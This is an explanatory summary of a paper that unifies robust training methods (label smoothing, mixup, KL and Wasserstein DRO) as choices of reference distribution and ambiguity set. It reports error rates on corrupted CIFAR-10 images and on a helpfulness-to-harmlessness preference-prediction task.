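*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes robust training by three choices: a reference distribution, an ambiguity set around it, and whether to minimise the worst-case or best-case expected loss over that set. Label smoothing, input noise and mixup change the reference distribution and allow no other distributions in the set. DRO keeps the empirical distribution as the reference and enlarges the set. Farnia and Tse's set of distributions with matched averages would also fit this scheme, but pNML would not, because it minimises regret instead of expected loss.

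The scheme links ERM and group DRO through the logarithmic term of the KL dual, applied to group losses ℓ_g with proportions p_g:

τ ln Σ p_g exp(ℓ_g/τ).

This is the ordinary average loss when τ is very large, and it becomes the highest group loss as τ approaches zero. If the group weights are limited to a KL ball, full group DRO on Waterbirds needs a radius of ln(4,795/56) = 4.45 nats, which is enough to put all the weight on the smallest group.

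Hanselle and colleagues trained the methods on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and compared them on corrupted versions of the test photographs. They chose settings using validation images that were clean, had other kinds of corruption, or had the same kind as the test images. Their Wasserstein method searches for a change to each input that raises the loss, much as adversarial training does. The table gives error rates.

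| Method | Settings chosen on clean images | On other corruptions | On the same corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| KL reweighting of examples | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Combination chosen by validation | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |

KL reweighting hardly helped, as one would expect when the corrupted images do not occur in training. Wasserstein DRO helped a great deal, with an error of 19.5% when its settings were chosen on clean validation images. But comparing methods on the same images did not identify it as the best, and the single method chosen that way had an error of 24.4%.

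The same problem appeared on a second task, in which a model learned which of two chatbot replies people found more helpful and then predicted which they found more harmless. ERM was wrong on 49.0% of the harmlessness comparisons, about as often as guessing. The combination that did best on the helpfulness data was still wrong on 47.4%. Choosing the combination on half of the harmlessness data instead reduced the error on the other half to 32.1%.
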